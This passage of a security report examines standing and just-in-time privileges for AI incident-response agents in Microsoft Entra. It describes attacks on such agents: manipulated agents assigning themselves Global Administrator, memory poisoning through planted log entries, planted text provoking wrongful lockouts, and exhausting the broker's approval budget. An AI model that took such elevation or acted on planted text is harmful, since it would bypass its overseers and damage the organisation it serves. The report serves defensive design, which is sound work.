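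In *Entra Agent IDs*, Bertram (2026) recommends a separate blueprint for each trust boundary, with no standing credentials on any blueprint. Blueprints can work without standing credentials because Entra lets them accept proof of identity from another platform instead of a stored secret.

If a vendor sells a responder to many organisations, the blueprint and its credential can stay in the vendor's directory. Each customer approves the blueprint once, and the vendor's credential then works for that customer's agents. A customer can't replace the credential if it leaks. The vendor may also hesitate to disable the blueprint, because disabling it can stop related agents at other customers, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation.

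### The people who manage agents

An attacker can also get an administrator to approve a malicious blueprint. Proofpoint's *BluePhishing* (2026) describes this as a way into an organisation, and Compass Security demonstrated a version in which one approval let it create agents in the victim's directory. One of those agents used a 20-minute token to add a login secret, valid for a year, to an unrelated application. An account that can approve blueprints therefore needs as much protection as the permissions it can approve.

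Compass Security also ran roughly 460 tests of who could change blueprints and agents, and 60 succeeded. A blueprint's owner could add a login credential and use it to act as any of the blueprint's agents. The owner may be the developer who built the responder, working from an ordinary account.

The Agent ID Administrator and AI Administrator roles had the same control over every blueprint. AI Administrator is also on Microsoft's June 2026 list of roles that agents may hold. If the role works the same way for an agent, a manipulated agent that held it could take over the responder. Compass Security doesn't report testing that case.

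The Agent ID Administrator role used to be even more powerful. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* reports that someone with only this role could take over service principals unrelated to agents. Silverfort reported the flaw to Microsoft on 1 March 2026, and Microsoft fixed it on 9 April, according to The Hacker News (2026).

An agent's sponsor has less technical control but can still do damage. According to the documentation log, sponsors can disable an agent but can't re-enable it. An attacker who took over the sponsor's account could disable the responder just before an intrusion, and the defenders would need an owner or administrator to re-enable it.

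### Agents that can grant their own elevation

Entra lets agents hold some permissions that control who gets elevated. Of the 1,041 permissions in Compass Security's test, Entra blocked only 97, and Compass Security judged that six of the others could threaten the whole directory:

- Two let the agent change who holds or is eligible for an Entra role (RoleAssignmentSchedule.ReadWrite.Directory and RoleEligibilitySchedule.ReadWrite.Directory).
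- Three give similar control over membership of groups through PIM, and such groups can carry powerful roles (PrivilegedAccess.ReadWrite.AzureADGroup, PrivilegedAssignmentSchedule.ReadWrite.AzureADGroup and PrivilegedEligibilitySchedule.ReadWrite.AzureADGroup).
- One lets the agent change registered applications, including by adding login credentials to them (Application.ReadUpdate.All).

Compass Security demonstrated the danger with an agent that had permission to change active role assignments. Acting as an attacker who had taken over the blueprint owner's account, Compass obtained the agent's ten-minute token and used it to make the owner a permanent Global Administrator. Entra completed the request in about a second, too quickly for a person to review it.

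An attacker who manipulated such an agent wouldn't need to steal an account first. The agent could give itself the elevation it is supposed to request, without approval or a time limit. Entra's rules restrict which roles an agent can hold, but in the demonstration they didn't restrict which role the agent could assign to a person with its token. Microsoft's "PIM-only mode", introduced in November, might prevent the permanent assignment because it blocks standing assignments. Compass Security ran its tests before that release.

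An administrator would have to grant the permission first, and Compass Security gives no figures on how often that happens. It could happen if a developer saves time by running the responder under the same identity as the workflow that gives it a temporary role, because that workflow needs permission to assign roles.

It is unclear whether Microsoft has blocked the six permissions since. None was on Microsoft's published list of blocked permissions as of January 2026, and Microsoft says its restrictions will evolve. On 5 November 2026, Bertram still described the restrictions as covering only part of Microsoft Graph. The documentation log shows no relevant change, but it doesn't cover the page that contains the list. An organisation can find out by trying to assign the permissions to an agent in a test directory.

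The January list includes User.EnableDisableAccount.All, a permission that only covers enabling and disabling accounts. Entra may therefore block a responder from disabling an account while allowing it to make someone a Global Administrator.

According to the documentation log, agents can now hold custom roles, which the June rules prohibited. An organisation may therefore be able to build a narrow containment role for its responder, if Entra allows the necessary permissions in a custom role.

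### The broker and its policies

If an organisation routes all its agents' changes through one broker, the broker needs permission to make every one of them. In He and Yu's design, only the broker can take on the powerful administrative roles. To argue that the design is secure, they assume that nobody has tampered with the broker, its database, the service that announces revocations or the cloud platform's access rules, and that the signing keys are safe. An attacker who stole the admission service's key could sign a certificate for any change the broker can make. The broker's checks would pass, because they compare the request with a certificate that the attacker wrote.

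Emergency accounts also keep standing power. He and Yu expect people to need a separate way to make changes during failures such as a network outage or a lost connection to the revocation service. An authorised person signs an emergency request, and the broker carries it out if the emergency policy allows it. Each use triggers an alert and leaves a permanent record. An organisation should never store the credentials for these accounts on a machine where an agent runs commands.

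Anyone who can edit the broker's policies can change what it grants without attacking the broker itself. Suppose the organisation keeps a table of the permissions that each kind of alert unlocks. If an attacker changes one line so that a malware alert on a laptop also unlocks the right to disable administrators, the broker will follow the altered table and grant that right each time. A second person should review every change to the table. The responder shouldn't be able to edit the table, because it could then widen its own future access.

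### Tool servers that keep their own credentials

A responder can have no credentials while the tool server it calls holds a token that works all day. If the tool server accepts requests at any time, the organisation has hidden the standing privilege from the model without removing it. Removing it would require the tool server to get a new credential from the broker for each approved action, or at least to refuse containment requests outside an elevation window.

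Tool servers often have more access than their job requires. Surapani and colleagues cite research by Bühler and others on servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Many of these servers have broad access to the machine they run on, so an attacker who took one over could reach whatever else that machine stores.

A tool server can also give an agent new powers without anyone changing a role, which Surapani and colleagues call tool-set drift. For example, a vendor might add a file-deletion function to its EDR connector. If the connector's token already permits deletion, the responder can then delete files, although nobody approved it. Surapani and colleagues recommend a new approval whenever somebody adds a tool or changes its definition. They also suggest that organisations record which tools each agent can call, which data can influence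 it and who is accountable for it, since a list of credentials alone would not show such a change.

### Permission to read

The agent itself usually keeps permanent read access, because it has to read logs before anyone can know whether it needs more permissions. In He and Yu's design, agents keep permission to gather evidence and submit proposals. Microsoft says that read access across a whole directory may be acceptable for some data.

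A manipulated agent can misuse read access at any hour. Security logs can reveal which machines lack protection, which accounts are powerful and sometimes even a token that another program recorded by mistake. The agent also needs a way to pass this information on, so blocking its requests to outside addresses helps a lot.

Some read access can be temporary too. Microsoft's January list blocks several broad read permissions, including those for all files and all chats. A responder could have permanent access to alerts and login records but have to request access to an employee's files for a particular case.

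### What expiry does not undo

Expiry stops new requests but leaves in place everything the agent did while it had access.

| What the agent did while elevated | What remains afterwards | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Read a confidential file | The contents, in the model's context and anywhere the agent sent them | Nothing, if a copy has left the organisation |
| Created an account, a role assignment or a login secret | Access until that item's own end date, if it has one | Somebody finding and deleting it |
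| Added a rule that hides certain alerts | The rule | Somebody finding and deleting it |
| Saved a note based on planted text | The note, ready for the next elevation | Clearing the agent's memory |

In both of its demonstrations, Compass Security used a token that lasted 20 minutes or less to create access that lasted at least a year. An agent that is allowed to create accounts or credentials therefore has, in effect, lasting access, however short its window. A responder rarely needs to create either, so the simplest protection is to withhold those permissions. For other changes, the broker can record everything the agent creates during the window, and a person or a fixed program can remove whatever shouldn't remain.

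Planted text in the agent's memory is harder to find. Suppose an attacker sets off a minor alert on Monday and plants log entries suggesting that an engineer's account has been stolen. The responder has only read access, so it does no harm, but it saves a note about the suspicious engineer. On Thursday, a real intrusion on another machine leads to an elevation, and the responder reads its note and disables the engineer's account. An approver who checked Thursday's alert would find it genuine.

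Surapani and colleagues list memory poisoning among the reasons to revoke an agent's access, but someone has to notice the poisoning first. The proposed ban on combining untrusted input with powerful permissions might not help, because it applies within one session and a poisoned note carries over to later ones. The broker should therefore treat any session that loads notes from earlier sessions as one that has read untrusted data.

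An organisation could also start every elevated session with an empty memory. The agent would then forget useful facts, such as which harmless programs its users often run. People could keep those facts in a reviewed list that the agent can read but not change.

### Why a central broker can still be safer

A broker is a more valuable target than any one agent, but it is also much easier to check. The prototype by He and Yu has about 4,200 lines of code, not counting tests, so a small team can read all of it. It applies fixed checks and signs a record of every refusal and attempted change. Nobody can review a language model line by line. The broker also doesn't need to interpret log text, so an attacker can't mislead it with a plausible story. The attacker has to find a software flaw, steal a key or take over an administrator's account.

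Centralising also makes access easier to withdraw. He and Yu's broker can invalidate every unused certificate at once, which took 2.6 seconds on average and at most 5.2 seconds in their tests. Credentials the broker has already issued can remain valid for up to 15 minutes on AWS.

Besides the 4,200 lines, the organisation has to trust the database, the machines that run the broker and the cloud platform's access controls, all of which are far larger. He and Yu also let the admission service base its decision on a group of validators, which they acknowledge may be compromised or show "model bias". If those validators are language models that read the same logs as the responder, text planted in the logs can again influence the decision. The argument for a broker is strongest when the admission service uses fixed rules and facts that an outsider can't write.

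Microsoft is moving more of these decisions into its own platform. *Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring* (Kovacs, 2026) describes controls, in addition to Dynamic Permissions, that tighten an agent's access as its risk rises. Organisations that already use Entra avoid adding another central system to protect, but Entra's administrators become even more attractive to attackers.

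An organisation can limit the damage from a compromised broker by splitting its powers between brokers with separate keys and administrators. One broker could isolate machines, for example, and another could disable accounts. The administrators are people who need their permissions only occasionally, so the organisation can give them eligible roles, which they activate for a short period with a second factor and a colleague's approval.

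## What do these controls cost when a response is urgent?

Waiting for a person to approve an elevation can use up most of the time an average intruder needs to spread to a second machine. Automatic elevation through a credential broker adds less than a second. An organisation can therefore remove a responder's standing privilege without noticeably slowing the response, but it has to decide in advance which actions the responder may take without human approval.

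### How fast intruders spread

Security companies measure an intruder's speed by breakout time, which runs from taking over a first machine to reaching another. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells EDR software, reports an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025 and a fastest case of 27 seconds. ReliaQuest, which sells detection and response services, puts the average at 34 minutes. The fastest breakout it reports took four minutes, and the fastest data theft took six, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes*. The two averages are close enough that half an hour is a reasonable planning figure, although both companies profit when customers worry about being slow.

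Breakout time may already be too generous a measure. Columbus (2026) reports in *AI agents are making breakout time obsolete* that CrowdStrike is moving away from it because attackers' AI agents work so quickly. In an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation, an agent changed tactics 29 seconds after a security control blocked it. Seventeen minutes later, it had taken five scrambled passwords from the domain controller, the server that checks logins on a company network. However, Rapid7, another security vendor, finds that human operators still drive most of the attacks it tracks.

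Defenders can be much slower than attackers. In September 2026, AI agents attacked the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer-run organisation. *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds* (Paganini, 2026) reports that an agent gained full control of a server within seconds. According to Columbus, DIVD took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to first respond and another nine hours to contain it. Its volunteers had to assemble in person, so a staffed security team should be much faster.

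### One ransomware alert

Microsoft reports that Defender automatically isolated an employee's computer at QNET, a direct-selling company, 128 seconds after the first detection. Defender spent 102 seconds connecting the alerts and choosing to isolate the computer, 14 seconds starting the isolation and 12 seconds completing it. It acted under its own authority, so nobody had to grant it permission.

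Data on how long human approval takes is harder to find. In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers took a median of 16 to 39 seconds to decide, but they were already looking at the screen, while a real approver may be asleep or on another call.

Suppose an attacker takes over a laptop and, ten minutes later, runs a tool that copies stored passwords, a common step before ransomware. The EDR product raises an alert. The table shows the time from the alert to isolation, in minutes and seconds.

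| Step | Standing privilege | Automatic elevation | Human approval | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software analyses the alert and chooses isolation | 1:42 | 1:42 | 1:42 | Measured once, at QNET |
| Broker checks the request | – | 0:01 | 0:01 | Assumed, rounded up from He and Yu's tests |
| Approver notices the request | – | – | 10:00 | Assumed |
| Approver reads it and decides | – | – | 0:39 | Slowest median in the Hossain experiment |
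| Grant takes effect | – | 0:00–10:00 | 0:00–10:00 | Microsoft's maximum for Azure roles; assumed to apply here |
| Product isolates the laptop | 0:26 | 0:26 | 0:26 | Measured once, at QNET |
| **Total** | **2:08** | **2:09–12:09** | **12:48–22:48** | |

An intruder moving at the average breakout time CrowdStrike reports would reach a second machine 19 minutes after this alert. The approver has about 16 minutes to notice the request if the grant takes effect immediately, which is long enough, but only about six if the grant takes the full ten minutes, which is too short. An organisation can measure how long its own approvers take to notice by sending test requests at different hours, including 3 a.m.

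The delay before a grant takes effect is easier to remove. Microsoft warns that a new Azure role assignment can take up to ten minutes to take effect, although a program can shorten the delay by requesting a new token. Access that a managed identity gets through a group may take hours to take effect because of the identity's token cache. A broker like He and Yu's avoids the problem because it already has the role and only issues a narrower credential.

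With such a broker, standing privilege saves the responder about a second, which is a poor reason to keep it. *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026) summarises Microsoft's annual security report, which describes "too much standing access, too loosely enforced" as the core failure that the company's attack testers exploit. If an intruder spreads in 27 seconds, even a responder with standing privilege is too slow to protect the second machine.

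### When the responder can't get access

These controls can leave a responder without a permission it needs. Noyan's classifier did this on 21% of tasks, and the error can do serious harm during an attack. Microsoft (2025) describes an attack on a manufacturer by intruders using the Akira ransomware. Defender contained the ordinary user account they were using, but they then obtained a domain administrator's credentials. A responder limited to ordinary accounts could have contained only the user account. That limit protects administrators if the responder is manipulated, but it also prevents the responder from containing a stolen administrator account.

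The responder may also have permission for the wrong kind of action. Attackers can spread ransomware through Group Policy, the Windows feature that sends settings to many machines at once. Microsoft (2026) reports that Defender stopped such an attack at an educational institution with more than 2,000 devices before the ransomware went out. An agent that can only isolate individual laptops might never do so fast enough to stop an attack that spreads this way.

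If the identity platform goes down, the responder can't get new tokens and can use its existing ones only until they expire. Short token lifetimes therefore make the responder more dependent on the platform being available.

A broker that can't reach its policy service can either refuse every request or grant requests unchecked. Refusing is safer, because otherwise an attacker could remove a manipulated agent's limits by taking the policy service offline. Containment built into the EDR product may still work, since it doesn't use the responder's token.

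A compromised identity platform is worse than an unavailable one because an attacker who controls it can approve their own requests, disable the responder and issue tokens that every product accepts. Microsoft explains that restoring trust can involve replacing the key behind the network's login tickets, cleaning up Group Policy and checking who has access to what. Until trust is restored, defenders need some controls that don't rely on the platform, such as a firewall with its own local accounts.

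Attackers can also block a response by using up the responder's budget. With Parkinson and colleagues' example settings, the broker would automatically grant permission to isolate a machine only if the budget held at least 90 units. An empty budget refilling at 5 units a minute would take at least 18 minutes to reach that level, or 36 if earlier requests had doubled the number of units required.

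In the meantime, the broker would send the request to the agent's owner, whom the attacker can also overload. If 50 false requests are ahead of the real one and each takes 39 seconds, the owner reaches the real one after about 32 minutes, when the average intruder has already spread. Grouping related requests would shorten the queue. It also helps to put requests about important machines first, using the organisation's own inventory to identify them rather than the severity shown in an alert, which an attacker can influence.

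### Emergency-access accounts

An emergency-access account, often called a break-glass account, is an administrator account for times when normal access fails. It has standing privilege and is usually exempt from some login rules, because a faulty rule may have caused the lockout. Organisations typically keep two or more, store the passwords or hardware keys in a safe, and set an alert for every login.

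There is a case for letting an automated responder use an emergency account. If the identity platform fails at 3 a.m. and the nearest person with access to the safe holding the account's credentials is an hour away, ransomware could spread through the network before anyone arrives.

The case against letting the agent use an emergency account is stronger than the case for it. The account has no elevation window, cap or approval gate, so a manipulated agent that could reach it would escape all of those limits. An attacker could cause an outage to make the agent switch to the account. The organisation may also need the account to repair whatever the agent has done.

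A safer arrangement gives the responder a much smaller emergency power. A tool server could keep a separate credential that works during an outage but can isolate only employee laptops, and at most five of them. This is standing privilege, but a manipulated agent could do little with it. The responder could also phone the person who can open the safe.

The responder should not be able to disable emergency accounts. Microsoft lets customers exclude accounts from Defender's automatic containment, but advises against exclusions because they weaken protection. Emergency accounts are a sensible exception to that advice, particularly if somebody investigates every login to them.

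### The case for acting without approval

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI models to build and defend software, argues that some actions, such as quarantining a machine that is sending out data, can't wait for a person. If every such action needed approval, the approval would become a formality and the organisation would eventually drop it. The paper proposes an "action envelope", in which an accountable person decides beforehand which actions the software may take and within what bounds, and people review the actions afterwards. Every action in the envelope must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate.

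Several designs already work roughly this way. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a responder that takes only reversible actions on its own and must write a script to undo each one. It first tests each action on a simulated copy of the network to avoid mistakes such as isolating the only DNS server. Koutidis and colleagues point out that US government guidance for industrial control systems limits automated containment to actions that operators have vetted. Microsoft's automatic isolation applies only to workstations and ends after a set time.

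The evidence for this position is mostly about speed. At QNET, Microsoft saw no further malicious activity after the isolation, but this is a single success story from the company that sells the product. In a simulation by Canale, automatic containment cut the median time to contain an attack from 28.7 minutes to 8.9, but Canale assumed the human delay used in the comparison.

Canale's automatic policy also contained fewer attacks, 17 of 73 compared with 32 when a human reviewed every alert, partly because it let the model close alerts it classified as benign, including some real attacks. An organisation can let the model isolate a laptop immediately and still have a person check the alerts the model would close.

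The automatic policy took 16 actions a day, of which 2 were wrongful, such as isolating an engineer who was working on an incident. With seven justified actions for each wrongful one, acting without approval is worthwhile if a wrongful isolation does less than seven times the harm that a justified one prevents by happening sooner. This is probably true for an employee's laptop, but may well be false for a mail server.

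### When wrongful containment is the aim

An attacker can change that ratio by provoking containment. Enriquez (2026), in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, tested this on Defender in a laboratory network with 18 accounts. Without planting any text, he imitated an intruder working through several of the accounts until Defender confidently classified the activity as an attack. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), Defender then disabled all 18 accounts, including the local domain administrator, and nobody could use the domain.

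Real networks are larger, and careful settings might have prevented the lockout. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Institute, which published the research, told CSO Online that attackers can delay a response by using unconfigured tools to disrupt administrators' accounts. Microsoft declined to comment on the research. It recommends keeping automatic disruption on and excluding selected accounts or devices where necessary.

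An attacker can also plant text to provoke containment, and an agent that acts readily is an easier target. In *OpenSec* (2026), a test of incident-response agents, GPT-5.2 took a containment action at the fourth step, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 investigated for 70% of the exercise before taking one. Both models are now old, but an organisation could run the same comparison on current models before choosing one.

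The best-documented real lockout was an accident in April 2025, when Microsoft mistakenly logged some users' refresh tokens and then invalidated them. This set off false alerts about leaked credentials, and Entra locked the accounts. According to SOCRadar, Microsoft said the lockouts affected a small percentage of users between 4 and 9 a.m. UTC on 20 April, but Office 365 IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) describes a block the day before. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that Microsoft gave administrators conflicting explanations.

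Containment can also confuse the analysts it is supposed to help. Enriquez describes a real phishing incident in spring 2025 in which Defender disabled the victim's account and restricted logins on several machines. The analysts didn't realise that Defender had done this, suspected that the attacker was spreading, and called in the security leadership. A responder should therefore report each action where analysts will see it.

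Even a reversible action can last a long time, because somebody has to be sure that undoing it is safe. Mechdyne, an IT services company, describes a false alarm on a holiday evening that left clients' machines in quarantine. Its staff kept them offline until the supplier confirmed that the flagged file was harmless. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a design for an autonomous defender, explains that lifting containment early lets the attacker back in with the stolen credential, but the harm from keeping it in place grows each hour.

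Just-in-time elevation makes it harder to undo an isolation, because releasing a machine also takes permission. If the responder isolates a laptop by mistake and its elevation then expires, it can't release the laptop. Letting the responder keep the release permission would be risky, since a manipulated agent could then free an infected machine. It makes more sense for analysts to hold that permission permanently.

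### Setting the limits in advance

*SecODD* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a planned file transfer looks like ransomware and the responder isolates an important server. It recommends requiring two independent signs of ransomware before containment, and suspending the agent's authority after repeated false alarms about the same type of critical machine. The first rule helps with accidents, but it might not have stopped Enriquez, who produced activity that really did resemble an intrusion. Either capping the number of disabled accounts or excluding the administrator's account from automatic containment would have stopped Enriquez.

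A cap can also delay containment in a real outbreak. If ransomware reaches 40 laptops, a responder with a cap of five isolates five and needs approval for the rest. An attacker could also use up the cap on purpose, just as they could use up a budget. The organisation should therefore have the broker phone an analyst when the responder reaches its cap, and let the analyst approve isolating the other 35 laptops together, from a list that names each one.
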